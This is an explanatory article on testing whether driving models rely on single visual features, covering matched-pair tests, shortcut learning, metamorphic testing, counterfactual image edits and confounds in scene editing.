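# Testing whether a driving model depends on a single visual feature

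## What a single-feature test is and why recorded driving cannot replace it

A driving model is a trained network that turns camera images and other inputs into a planned path or into control commands such as steering and braking. A single-feature test measures whether the model's output depends on one visual feature, which is a nameable property of the visible scene, such as the colour of a traffic light or the presence of a stop line. The tester prepares two inputs that differ only in that feature, as far as possible, then runs the model on both and compares the outputs.

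Such a test is needed because the cues that predict a driver's action often occur together on the road. When a car pulls up at a junction, there is usually a red light above it, a stop line in front of it and stationary cars nearby, and the car has been slowing for some seconds. Any one of these would be enough to predict the stop. A model that stops there may be using any of them, or some mixture, and a recording of the stop looks the same in every case.

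### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two ways of building a self-driving car. In a modular system, separate programs detect objects, locate the car, plan and steer, so when something goes wrong engineers can look for the program at fault. In an end-to-end system, one network does the whole job. It has few intermediate outputs to inspect, so it is hard to find out why it fails, which makes single-feature tests useful.

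The earliest well-known end-to-end model is ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes a small network. A camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, feeds four hidden units, and these feed thirty output units that stand for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove for a few minutes while the network adjusted its weights to reproduce the person's steering. Training a model to copy a human driver is called imitation learning. NVIDIA used it in 2016 to train a far larger network that steered a commercial car on highways and residential streets. Other models output a planned path instead of a steering angle. ChauffeurNet, for example, took in a top-down drawing of the scene and output the next points the car should pass through.

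Many current driving systems are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built on a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together. They often generate written reasoning before planning a path. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) lists three inputs for such a model: the car's past path, a sequence of camera images, and text. The models compared in *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) each take four front-camera frames, a tenth of a second apart, and produce six candidate paths covering the next 6.4 seconds.

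A model's written reasoning does not settle whether its driving depends on a single feature. Alpamayo-R1, according to *DriveFoundry* (2026), couples a structured account of causes with the path it generates. If a model writes that it is stopping for a red light, that sentence is another output of the model and does not establish whether the path would change if the light changed. The explanation may be accurate, but the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that language models can hallucinate facts about the scene or produce rationales that lead to no action, and it calls for evidence from the driving itself.

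### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the model plans from recorded input, and its plan does not affect the next frame. If it plans a path onto the verge, the next frame still shows the road from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the car, usually in a simulator, and so change the next frame.

In 1992, Pomerleau described two weaknesses of open-loop scoring, which compares the network's steering with a person's on recorded images. It assumes that the person always steers correctly, and it covers only the benign situations that a competent driver gets into, so it cannot measure whether the network recovers from its own mistakes. *BLUE* (2026) also argues that present-day benchmarks hide errors that would compound during actual driving. Some benchmarks, such as NAVSIM, fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. NAVSIM runs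 the model once on a real frame, takes its four-second path, and simulates what would follow. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop and runs the model on 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, with fresh camera images after every planning step.

In open loop, the model's actions don't affect its inputs, so the two inputs continue to differ only in the tested feature. In closed loop, once the model brakes in one run but not the other, the two cars are in different places and every later image differs in many ways. The difference in outcome still traces back to the feature, but only the model's first response isolates the feature's effect. However, a closed-loop run is needed to show whether the car ends up in the junction.

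### Why good driving leaves the question open

If one model responds to a traffic light and another to the queue of cars beneath it, but both behave identically on every recorded frame, no score computed from those frames can distinguish them. More generally, scores are a poor guide to what a model uses. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a model's view of the current scene with stored memories of earlier drives at the same location, which can contain a crosswalk but not the present colour of a light. With these memories, the model scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with working cameras and 72.9 with neither. It still stopped at some red lights it could not see, mostly where the car's initial speed and acceleration already indicated braking. The substitution lowered performance much more on Bench2Drive, so the size of the problem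 depends on the benchmark.

A dashboard light is the standard example of how a model comes to rely on the wrong feature. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine training the same network twice on the same human driving. In scenario A, the input image shows the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In scenario B, a mask covers the dashboard. Both networks reach a low training error. On the road, model B brakes for pedestrians and drives well. Model A has learned to brake only when the light is on, because the light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings. But the light is an effect of braking and comes on only after braking has begun, so model A fails to brake when it should.

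Model A had strictly more information than model B and drove worse. Testing it on held-back human driving would not have exposed its reliance on the indicator light, because the light predicts braking just as well in that data. Changing the light directly would expose it, since model A brakes when the indicator is switched on in an image of an empty road and nothing else is changed.

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues built working equivalents. In one, they printed the player's previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen in Atari games, then trained networks to imitate expert play with and without the number. In Pong, the network with the number was better at predicting held-back expert moves but scored lower when it played. They also cite results by Wang and colleagues from driving in a simulated city. A network that received the car's past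 positions predicted human driving better than one without them, but it covered little more than half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes this family of failures as an ongoing hazard of imitation learning, with separate fixes for separate cases and no evidence that a fix for one works for another.

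Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on about two miles of a real four-lane divided highway. The median was grass the whole way and appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the processed image. The triangle grew as the vehicle moved left, so its size was a good guide to how far to steer right. The network's weights gave that corner great influence and gave the centre and bottom of the image very little. On 32 test images where a guardrail replaced the grass, the network's steering error was more than double its average over the full set of 180.

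The guardrail figure alone is weak evidence, since images with guardrails might simply be harder. Pomerleau largely removed that doubt by training a second network on the same images with one change. In three presentations out of four, he painted in an artificial patch or changed the brightness of an existing one, mostly towards the upper corners. This network steered about as well on the guardrail images as on the rest. On the highway, the original network drove for about four miles, until it reached a bridge with concrete barriers instead of grass. The vehicle swerved and the safety driver had to intervene. The second network crossed the same bridge and kept going for 21.2 miles.

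The story is often retold in accounts of opaque AI. *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, a 2016 Scientific American article based partly on an interview with Pomerleau, reports that he found the cause only after extensively testing the network's responses to different visual stimuli. The thesis also explains why more driving would probably not have helped, which the popular version leaves out. Over many miles of highway, grass is a good cue and bridges are rare. Using the grass slightly lowers the network's error on thousands of images and raises it on only a handful, so the network can keep relying on grass even after training on a longer stretch.

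### The matched pair and the effect of a feature

The grass was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicted the right action in the training data but was not the reason that action was right. A shortcut can also be an artifact of image processing. When Pomerleau shifted camera images sideways to simulate a car off-centre, his first method left a smear along one edge, and the smear's length correlated with the correct steering direction. *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* reports that the network learned to steer by the smear and then performed poorly on the road, where there was no smear.

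To find out whether a model uses a given feature, a tester needs a matched pair, two test inputs meant to differ only in that feature. The model shows dependence on the feature if its output changes when only the feature changes. Any other difference between the inputs that could explain the response is a confound. One of the images Pomerleau made for training could serve as the second input in a matched pair. It shows an ordinary highway scene in which only the grass patch was altered, from dark to bright.

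Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, give the definition that fits this procedure. They wrote it for image classifiers, but it carries over to a driving model without change:

effect of F = E[ f(x) | do(F = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(F = 0) ]

Here *x* is the input, *f*(*x*) is a number taken from the model's output, such as how hard it plans to brake, and E is the average over a set of scenes. The expression do(F = 1) means that someone has set the feature to present in every scene and left everything else unchanged. The expression do(F = 0) means that they have set it to absent instead. Medical statisticians call the difference between the two averages the average treatment effect. With matched pairs of scenes, the estimate is the mean, over all pairs, of the output with the feature minus the output without it.

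This definition can cause two problems. First, effects in opposite directions can cancel in a signed average. If a parked van pushes the planned path left in half the scenes and equally far right in the other half, the mean sideways shift is zero although the model responded to the van every time. For planned paths, testers therefore usually measure the path deviation, the distance in metres between the paths planned with and without the feature, which cannot cancel because it is never negative. Second, the tester has to specify what "absent" means. A traffic light that is not red is green, amber, unlit or missing, and a model may respond differently to each. Goyal and colleagues assume that one can change a single concept and leave all others as they were, but note that this may fail when concepts exclude each other.

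Recorded driving offers a different quantity, and it is easy to mistake for the effect:

observed difference = E[ f(x) | F = 1 ] − E[ f(x) | F = 0 ]

Recorded driving involves no intervention on the feature. It only allows a comparison between scenes that happen to contain the feature and scenes that don't, and those scenes also differ in everything else that tends to accompany the feature.

### A worked example

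An invented set of 1,000 frames shows a car approaching a junction, half with a red light and half with a green one. There is a stopped car ahead in 90% of the red-light frames and 10% of the green-light frames. The model under test ignores traffic lights and plans to brake at 3 m/s² if there is a stopped car ahead, and not at all otherwise.

| Light | Stopped car ahead | Frames | Planned braking |
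|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 450 | 3 m/s² |
| Red | No | 50 | 0 |
| Green | Yes | 50 | 3 m/s² |
| Green | No | 450 | 0 |

An analyst working from the recordings averages the red frames and gets (450 × 3 + 50 × 0) / 500 = 2.7 m/s². The green frames give (50 × 3 + 450 × 0) / 500 = 0.3 m/s². The observed difference is 2.4 m/s², which looks like a strong response to red lights.

A matched-pair test uses two versions of each of the 1,000 frames, one with the light red and one with it green, and leaves the cars where they are. With every light red, the model brakes in the 500 frames that have a stopped car, and its braking averages 1.5 m/s² across all 1,000 frames. With every light green, it brakes in the same 500 frames and the average is the same, so the effect of the light is zero. Comparing each frame with and without a stopped car, while leaving the lights unchanged, gives an effect of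 3 m/s².

A sensible human would brake in the 550 of these 1,000 frames that contain a red light or a stopped car. The model does what the human would do in 950 frames, so it would also pass a casual inspection. In the other 50, it drives through a red light.

The analyst could have got the right answer without editing an image by comparing only the frames with no car ahead, where the 50 red and 450 green frames give zero against zero. This works here because the example has a single rival cue, which the analyst knows about and has recorded for every frame. Real junctions also have stop lines, brake lights in the next lane and pedestrians stepping off the kerb. Ten such yes-or-no cues split the recordings into 1,024 groups, many of them empty or nearly so. In most of the 50 red frames, the human driver was also already braking for the light, so the red light coincides with the car's own falling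 speed. If two cues always occur together in the recordings, no regrouping can separate them. Goyal and colleagues take much the same view of natural images. They see no hope, in most cases, of accounting for every confounding factor, so they consider it better to intervene on the image or approximate doing so.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model relies on a correlation just because it was in the training data. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green, so the network could have used colour as a shortcut. Yet when they flipped the colour of each bar and changed nothing else, the network gave the same answers, which means the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that scores how much a concept matters to a network but does not correct for such correlations, gave colour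 its maximum score of 1.0. Training data can show which shortcuts were available, but a tester has to change the cue to find out whether the network used one.

### Whether it depends, whether it should, and whether it matters

A clear result from matched pairs shows that the model depends on the feature, but not that this dependence is a fault, though people often confuse the two. For example, a model that brakes when a traffic light turns red should depend on the light.

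*CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a planner relies on an object from whether it should. It defines reliance as the change in the planned path when the object is removed from the planner's internal list of detections. This is similar to a matched-pair test, but the camera image stays unchanged. *CADET* then scores whether the object could physically affect the car, based on the object's position, speed, type and detection confidence. High reliance on an object that could not affect the car counts as spurious. This method suits vehicles and pedestrians, but it would not help with traffic lights, which matter because of traffic law rather than any risk of collision.

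Guo and colleagues applied the method to SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames of real driving. On average, objects that could matter influenced the plan about nine times as much as objects that could not. But in a typical frame, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046 on their relative scale). This comparison is somewhat biased against the planner because it sets the largest of many values against a mean. Still, it shows that a planner that is sound on average can depend on the wrong object in particular frames.

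Where the car goes affects whether a dependence causes harm. Pomerleau trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network relied heavily on the ditch and drove without trouble. The same dependence made it swerve from side to side when it drove back the other way, with the ditch on its left. In the worked example, by contrast, the harm comes from a dependence the model lacks.

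Closed-loop tests can measure how much worse a model drives without identifying the cause. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs familiar routes in CARLA with versions containing situations the models had not seen in training. Success rates fall by 22.8% on average in the changed versions, and the paper attributes much of this drop to shortcut learning. But the changes cover appearance, road layout and the behaviour of other road users, so the size of the drop does not show which feature a given model was using.

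## Choosing the feature and stating in advance what the model should do

Before making a matched pair, the tester has to choose a feature. The first idea is usually vague, for example that the model "may rely on the background". No result could refute this, because the background takes in everything from the clouds to the shop fronts, and almost any change in any output could count as reliance. A testable version fixes the feature, its two values, the scenes, the output and the expected response. Here is an invented version for a model that might react to coloured buildings:

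| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Feature | Colour of the nearest building front on the right |
| Two values | Grey and red |
| Scenes | Daytime city streets, car moving at 30 to 50 km/h, no traffic light in view, nothing within 40 m ahead |
| Output | Distance the planned path covers in the next three seconds |
| Expected response | A difference of less than 0.5 m between the two images |

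At 40 km/h a car covers about 33 m in three seconds, so the limit allows a difference of about 1.5%. The choice of scenes can also decide the result. If the car is already stopped at a red light, a red building cannot slow it further, so a test made up of such frames would find no dependence whatever the model had learned.

*AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to turn traffic rules into statements of this sort. Each has three parts: "Given" (the type of road), "When" (the change to the scene) and "Then" (what the car should do). For example, one rule requires drivers to stop at a steady red light before entering a crosswalk or intersection. The resulting statement is that, given a car approaching an intersection, when the tester adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down. A separate step matches each statement to recordings with a suitable road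 type, speed and steering angle.

But the wording does not specify what the original scene has in place of the red light. If that scene has no traffic light, a model that slows for every light, including green ones, would pass.

### Three kinds of expected response

The tester can expect the output to stay the same, to change in a stated direction, or to change by a stated amount.

In the building example, the model's behavior should not change. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes a similar test that narrows the lane but keeps its direction and angle, so the car's path should stay the same within a margin of error. Some margin is nearly always necessary because there is rarely only one safe path.

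*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists several expectations about the direction in which the car's behavior should change. The car should slow down when the tester puts a vehicle or a pedestrian in front of it, turns day into night, or turns sunshine into rain. These expectations are easy to agree on, but a model could meet one by slowing by only 0.1 km/h for a pedestrian in its lane, so it makes sense to also require a minimum reduction in speed.

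Predicting how much the model's plan should change requires a calculation. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s has to stop at a line 25 m ahead. The steady braking required is v²/(2d) = 100/50 = 2 m/s², where v is the speed and d the distance. If the tester moves the line 5 m closer and changes nothing else, the planned stopping point should also move 5 m closer, and the braking should rise to 100/40 = 2.5 m/s². A model that moves its stopping point by only 1 m would pass a test that checked only the direction of the change, but it fails one that also checks the amount. It may be using the line to predict that it has to stop, and something else to decide exactly where.

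An expectation applies to only one output. On a straight road, rain is a fair reason to slow down but not to turn the wheel, so the model's steering should not react to rain, though its speed may. An expectation also applies only to the stated scenes. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* includes a rule that a car steering around an obstacle should keep the same steering when the tester adds more road users. That is reasonable if they are on the far pavement, but if one is standing where the car was about to swerve, the model should change its steering.

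### Where these expectations come from

Software engineers developed this way of stating expectations for programs whose correct output is hard to know. They call it metamorphic testing, and Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, cite a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu as its source. The method checks a relation between two outputs, so nobody needs to know the right answer for either. Few people can give the sine of 1.3 from memory, but anyone can check that a program's answer for −1.3 is the negative of its answer for 1.3. *DeepRoad* (2018) uses the sine function as its illustration and writes the general form as:

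p( f_I(i) ) = f_O( p(i) ) for every input i

For a driving model, *i* is the original image and *p* is the model. The function f_I is the edit, and f_O is what the edit should do to the output. If the tester expects no change, f_O returns the original output. If the tester expects a change of a stated amount, f_O is a calculation like the one for the stop line. If the tester expects only a direction of change, they replace the equals sign with "less than" or "greater than".

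Tian and colleagues applied the idea to three steering networks that had placed well in a competition run by the online school Udacity. They blurred recorded images, changed their brightness and contrast, shifted and rotated them slightly, and added artificial rain and fog. The steering angle was supposed to stay roughly the same. Exact equality would have raised too many false alarms, so they used a looser rule:

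(human angle − model's angle on the edited image)² ≤ λ × (model's mean squared error on the original images)

The tester chooses λ. With λ = 5, the three networks broke the rule 6,339 times. Tian and colleagues checked these cases by hand and judged the steering safe in 130 of them.

The total depends heavily on λ. The published counts add up to nearly 39,700 violations at λ = 1 and about 3,460 at λ = 10, with the other settings unchanged. A tester who picks the limit after seeing the outputs can make the same network look very bad or quite good, which is the main reason to state the expectation in advance. The total also doesn't show how uneven the results were. One network in fog accounts for 4,112 of the 6,339 violations.

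Another problem with using the rule to measure dependence is that it compares the model's steering on the edited image with a human's steering, not with the model's steering on the original. If a network steers badly in clear weather and steers the same way in fog, the rule counts a violation even though the fog did not affect its steering.

Some edits also change the correct steering. Tian and colleagues left edits such as rotations of as much as 30 degrees out of their count because they could not tell what the steering should be without looking at the picture. Fog alters the whole image, so *DeepTest* measures robustness to weather more than dependence on any one feature.

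### Finding candidates with saliency maps

Researchers can find features to test in traffic rules and in past failures, such as ALVINN's reliance on grass. They can also find them by examining the model, for example with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that seem to matter most to the network's output.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, made such maps for PilotNet, a steering network that NVIDIA had introduced the year before. PilotNet passes each image through five layers of feature maps, grids of numbers that are high where the layer has detected a pattern. The method averages the maps within each layer. It then enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the original image. A spot is bright only if it is active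 at every level. The bright areas included lane lines and the bottoms of cars, the parked cars along the edge of a street with no lane lines, and the grass verge on another road. A crosswalk line running across the road stayed dark.

This calculation leaves out the last part of the network, which turns the feature maps into a steering command, so a bright area might still have little effect on the steering. Bojarski and colleagues checked by moving things. They took every pixel above a brightness threshold and widened those areas by 30 pixels. Then they made three kinds of test image:

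- one with only the bright areas shifted sideways,
- one with only the rest of the image shifted,
- one with the whole image shifted.

Shifting the bright areas of the image changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest of the image had a much smaller effect. These comparisons use the median change in steering over 200 images.

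The comparison with the whole-image shift makes the result convincing because it gives a scale for "large" and "small". But lane lines, cars and road edges all moved together, so the result supports only the importance of the bright areas as a group. It does not establish that PilotNet depends on lane lines or any other single feature. The 30-pixel border, whose width the team chose by trial, also moved some of the surroundings. And a median over 200 images could hide a few in which the background influenced steering more than the bright areas did.

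A map of this kind also doesn't show a tester what to change. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that highlighting a traffic light doesn't show whether its colour mattered, and highlighting a pedestrian doesn't show whether the direction they were facing mattered. It also cites earlier work in which some saliency methods highlighted edges in the image regardless of which network was being studied. A tester can use the map to decide where to look, but has to choose the feature's two values some other way.

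### Searching for the smallest edit that changes the decision

A computer can also search for a small, realistic edit that flips the model's decision. Researchers call the result a counterfactual explanation. Unlike a saliency map, it includes values from before and after the edit.

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, built such a search for street scenes. Their test model gave only one of two answers, "move forward" or "stop or slow down". The search goes as follows:

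1. A segmentation network labels every pixel as road, car, building, traffic light and so on.
2. An encoder summarises the appearance of each category as a list of numbers, called a code.
3. A generator can rebuild the image from the labels and the codes.
4. The search adjusts the codes in 100 small steps, and the labels stay fixed. Each step tries to bring the decision closer to the opposite answer without moving the codes far from their original values.

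In symbols, with *S* for the labels, *z* for the codes, *G* for the generator and *M* for the driving model, the search minimises:

decision loss( M(G(S, z)), opposite answer ) + λ × Σ (change in each category's code)²

The first term is large while the model keeps its original answer. The second penalises large edits, and λ (here 0.3) sets the balance between the two terms. Because the labels are fixed, the edits can change how objects look but not where they are. The user can also restrict the edits to one category.

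In one image where the model's decision was to stop, the search turned the traffic light green and also switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, so it was unclear whether both changes were needed. Jacob and colleagues ran the search again with only the traffic light free to change, and the decision still flipped to "move forward", even though a stopped car was blocking the way. When they allowed changes only to buildings, green or red gleams on the façades could also flip the decision. This finding is a much better starting point than "it may rely on the background", and it leads almost directly to the statement about building fronts above.

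*OCTET*, from the same laboratory, can edit single objects, whereas *STEEX* tends to restyle all the cars at once even when only one matters. *OCTET*'s generator represents a scene as up to 40 "blobs". Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, and a separate code for its appearance. An encoder estimates the blobs for a given photograph, and a second stage refines them until the rebuilt image resembles the photograph and produces similar activity inside the driving model. The search then changes the blobs to flip the decision, with a penalty that favours changing only a few. It can move a car as well as repaint it, and it can add an object by activating an unused blob.

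Zemni and colleagues found that editing an image to move parked cars closer on the left, or to add a double line to the road, could flip a model's answer on whether the car may go left. They also tested whether such edits help people find a flaw. They trained a model so that cars on either side of the road could affect its answer about turning right, then showed its decisions to 40 people, half of whom also saw the edited images. When asked to describe what they had understood of the model, 65% of those who saw the edits mentioned the left side, and none of the others did. The scoring was crude because it only counted people who used the word "left", but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. About a third of the people who saw the edits still missed the flaw.

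A successful search still falls short of proving dependence on the feature it points to:

- The edit may combine several changes, as with the traffic light and the brake lights.
- The generator never rebuilds the photograph perfectly. Jacob and colleagues note that regions outside the chosen category may also differ slightly from the original. At the least, the tester should compare the edited image with the rebuilt one, not with the photograph.
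- The search keeps going until something works. *STEEX* flipped more than 99.5% of decisions for every model Jacob and colleagues tried, so the mere fact that it found an edit is close to uninformative.
- A yes-or-no decision can flip on a tiny change. If the model put 51% on "stop" before the edit and 49% after it, the feature had little influence.

A user can also direct the search to the wrong place. Samadi, Shirian and colleagues argue in *SAFE* that a user who restricts *STEEX* to traffic lights may miss a smaller edit elsewhere. Their method uses a saliency map to decide where to make changes, which removes the user's bias but brings back the weaknesses of saliency maps.

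The searches are still just as useful for finding candidates. The tester should write each candidate down as a full statement, with one feature and an expected response, and then test it on scenes that were not used in the search.

### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant

Expecting no change in the model's behaviour assumes that the feature should not matter. Hardly anyone would dispute that for the colour of a building, but it is open to debate for other road users, and there are two main ways of settling the question.

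One way is to ask people. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) did this for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Five people looked at each 20-second scene and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would influence a human driver in any way, including any they were unsure about. A road user counted as relevant if at least one of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of road users met this standard.

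Roelofs and colleagues then deleted all the others and tested models that predict the path of the recording car. These models use positions and a map instead of camera images, so the deletion needed no image editing. Each model predicts six paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six. Across the models, the deletion changed this error by 25–38%.

That figure uses the absolute value of each change, so gains and losses do not cancel. For one model, MultiPath++, the mean error rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, but the average absolute change per scene was 0.141 m.

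Models depended less on irrelevant road users than on relevant ones when Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of each. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 m on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 m. Deleting all the irrelevant ones, which are far more numerous, changed it by 0.131 m. Part of this larger effect may come from the emptiness of the resulting scenes, which are rare in the training data. The team also suspects that models use other vehicles to infer where the road is, even though they have a map. With the irrelevant vehicles gone, one model predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road.

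The labels have weaknesses too. Of the road users labeled relevant, 24% had been marked by only one of the five people. Requiring two votes would have switched roughly 3% of all road users from relevant to irrelevant. The instructions also left out indirect effects. In a queue of five cars, people were to mark only the one directly ahead, though the first car's braking can affect the driver a few seconds later. Labeling is also slow and expensive because someone has to look at every scene.

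The other way is to use a physical rule. Guo and colleagues do this in *CADET*, where they calculate an object's relevance as:

ρ = c × max(π, τ) × ω

Here *c* is the detector's confidence that the object is there. The value π is how far the object, now or in the near future, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The value τ rises towards 1 as a collision gets closer and is zero if the two are not on course to collide. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The score for misplaced reliance is then:

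score = I × (1 − ρ) × (1 + λσ)

*I* is the change in the plan when the object is removed, divided by the largest such change in the frame. The last factor raises the score if the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun and rain, and it does not apply when each object appears in only one frame. The score is zero if ρ is 0.6 or more. A score above 0.5 counts as a fault.

A car parked beside the road with c = 0.9, π = 0.1, τ = 0 and ω = 1 has a relevance of 0.09. If removing it changes the plan 80% as much as removing the most influential object in the frame, its score is 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.73, so the rule flags it. A car straight ahead with π = 0.9 has a relevance of 0.81, so the rule never flags it, however much the planner relies on it.

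But the parked car's driver may be about to open the door, or the car may hide a child, so a careful driver would leave more room. The instructions for *Causal Agents* cover this case because a road user counts as relevant if the driver would respond to something it is likely to do. The physical rule uses position and speed, so a stationary car outside the corridor scores close to zero. Guo and colleagues report a related mistake, in which the rule sometimes flags a slow, distant vehicle that is starting to cut in.

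The scaling of *I* is also a concern because the rule divides by the largest change in the frame. Some object therefore always scores 1, even in a frame where no object noticeably changes the plan. If that object is irrelevant, the rule flags it.

*CADET* also includes three measures for a planner as a whole, and they correspond to two of the kinds of expectation above:

- The Causal Stability Index is 1 minus the average change in the plan when irrelevant objects are altered. It expects no change.
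- The Causal Response Index is the share of cases in which the plan moves the right way when a relevant object changes, for example when the car ahead brakes. It expects a direction.
- The Causal Consistency Score is 1 minus the average change in the plan when only the style of the scene changes, such as from day to night. It also expects no change.

None of them checks for a stated amount.

On the planner SparseDrive, the rule flagged 1.63 objects per frame, compared with 2.26 when objects were judged by influence alone, without the physical rule. When Guo and colleagues hid the flagged objects from the planner, its stability index rose from 0.887 to 0.896. Some of this small gain is automatic, because removing an object that is already hidden cannot change the plan. The average distance from the human driver's path grew from 0.89 m to 0.96 m, which Guo and colleagues treat as essentially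 unchanged. The increase could also hint that some of the flagged objects mattered, or that the planner performs poorly with missing objects.

The rule did much better in 400 artificial scenes, where 95% of the objects it flagged were real faults and it found 89% of all the faults. But Guo and colleagues had themselves decided that objects such as mailboxes and billboards were irrelevant, and had placed most of them off the car's path. The result shows that the formula works if that view of relevance is correct, but it cannot show that a real parked car is irrelevant.

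The traffic rules that Liang and colleagues start from are a better authority for traffic lights, signs and road markings. For the parked car, the tester can state a range of acceptable responses instead of choosing between "relevant" and "irrelevant". The statement can allow the model to slow by up to 5 km/h or move up to half a metre away, and count it as a fault only if the model stops or swerves further.

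## What else changes when one feature of a real scene changes

Two scenes that differ in only one feature can be very hard to produce. Things in a street depend on each other, so changing one of them in a photograph often leaves something that no longer fits, or accidentally alters something else. Either problem can spoil the comparison, but a tester who knows where to look can catch most such problems.

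### Traces outside the object

Suppose a tester erases a braking car from a night-time image of a wet road but leaves the red glare of its brake lights on the asphalt. If the model still slows down, the tester may conclude that it does not depend on the car ahead, even though the model may be responding to the glare.

A shadow can determine whether a network detects an object, as van Dijk and de Croon found in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019). They tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates distances from a single photograph. When they pasted a fridge and a dog into a street image, the network's distance map showed flat road where the objects stood. When they added a dark shadow under each, both objects appeared in the map, though the fridge was cut off at the gap between its two doors. Nearly every car in the street images they used has a dark shadow beneath it.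 MonoDepth does not drive, but a driving model trained on similar images could learn the same cue. If a test then erased a car but left its shadow, the shadow might affect the model much as the car did.

*EffectLearner* (2026), a method for removing objects from video, includes a checklist of the traces an object can leave in a scene. It covers shadows, reflections, glows, duplicates in mirrors and windows, and physical traces such as splashes, smoke and dust. A lorry on a wet motorway leaves a cloud of spray behind it. Headlamps are especially hard to remove cleanly because removing a light source changes the lighting of the whole scene, as *ROSE* (2025) points out.

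In a video, an erased object can leave a patch of light or dark that moves as the object did. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues checked for such traces in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), after erasing objects that VLA models had named in their written reasoning. They discarded any pair of original and edited scenes that still showed evidence of the object, such as taillight glare from an erased car. Some removal tools also erase shadows, but others, such as *DORS* (2026), can leave them in the image, so a person still has to check the results.

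### Cues that normally come along

The red light and the stop line are the familiar example. In *RedLight-VLA*, Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) train a VLA model to predict the light's colour and the line's position separately. But when they score its driving, they group all frames that contain either cue, so the score cannot show which one the model uses.

Changes to other cars' brake lights are easy to overlook. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) ran 288 scenarios in a learned simulator, once with working brake lights and turn signals on the other vehicles and once without. For Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA model from NVIDIA, the lights altered the front-camera images in 36% of the scenarios, and the car's behaviour changed in about a quarter of them. So an edit that also switches off brake lights, as the *STEEX* search did, adds a serious confound.

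Image editors can change features the user didn't ask them to change, because they learn from photographs in which those features occur together. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, describe a collection of portraits in which most older people are men and most younger people are women. An editor that learned from these portraits may turn a woman into a man when asked only to make her look older. Similarly, an editor trained on street photographs could add a stop line when asked only to add a red light.

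The tester can catch unintended changes by subtracting one image of the pair from the other and looking for differences outside the area meant to change. Tang and Law, in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, use a stricter filter. They edit street photographs to find out which changes raise a model's score for how safe a place looks, and keep an edit only if the image still shows the same place and the change is local, realistic and plausible. A vision-language model checks the edits, so any flaw it cannot detect will get through.

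If the stop line and the queue are identical in both images, they cannot explain a difference between the outputs. They can still hide a dependence on the traffic light, because either may be enough on its own to make the model stop.

### Background that a removal uncovers

When a tester removes a parked van from an image, an inpainting tool has to fill the gap with generated background, because the camera did not record what was behind the van. The tool may paint an empty kerb, a driveway or the mouth of a side street. If it paints a side street and the planned path then moves 0.5 m to the right, the cause may be the missing van or the new street.

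Generating several fills helps separate the effect of removing the van from the effect of the details invented to replace it. If the model's path moves about 0.5 m whichever fill is used, and differs by only 0.05 m between fills, the invented details matter little. If the paths for different fills lie 0.4 m apart, the test is mostly measuring the effect of those details. Another frame of the recording may also show what was really behind the van, since the camera often gets a view of that area as the car draws level with it.

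Even a convincing removal leaves open space where the van was, and the model may move over because there is room, even if it doesn't respond to vans as such. The tester can report the comparison as "van against empty kerb" or, if the hypothesis is specifically about vans, replace the van with a skip of the same size.

### Other inputs that still carry the old fact

The model in *RedLight-VLA* receives five front-camera frames spanning about half a second, the car's own speeds and accelerations over 1.6 seconds, a map, and a set of goal points. If a tester turns the light green in only the newest frame, the other four still show red, so the input shows a light that has just changed. That may require a different response than a light that has been green all along.

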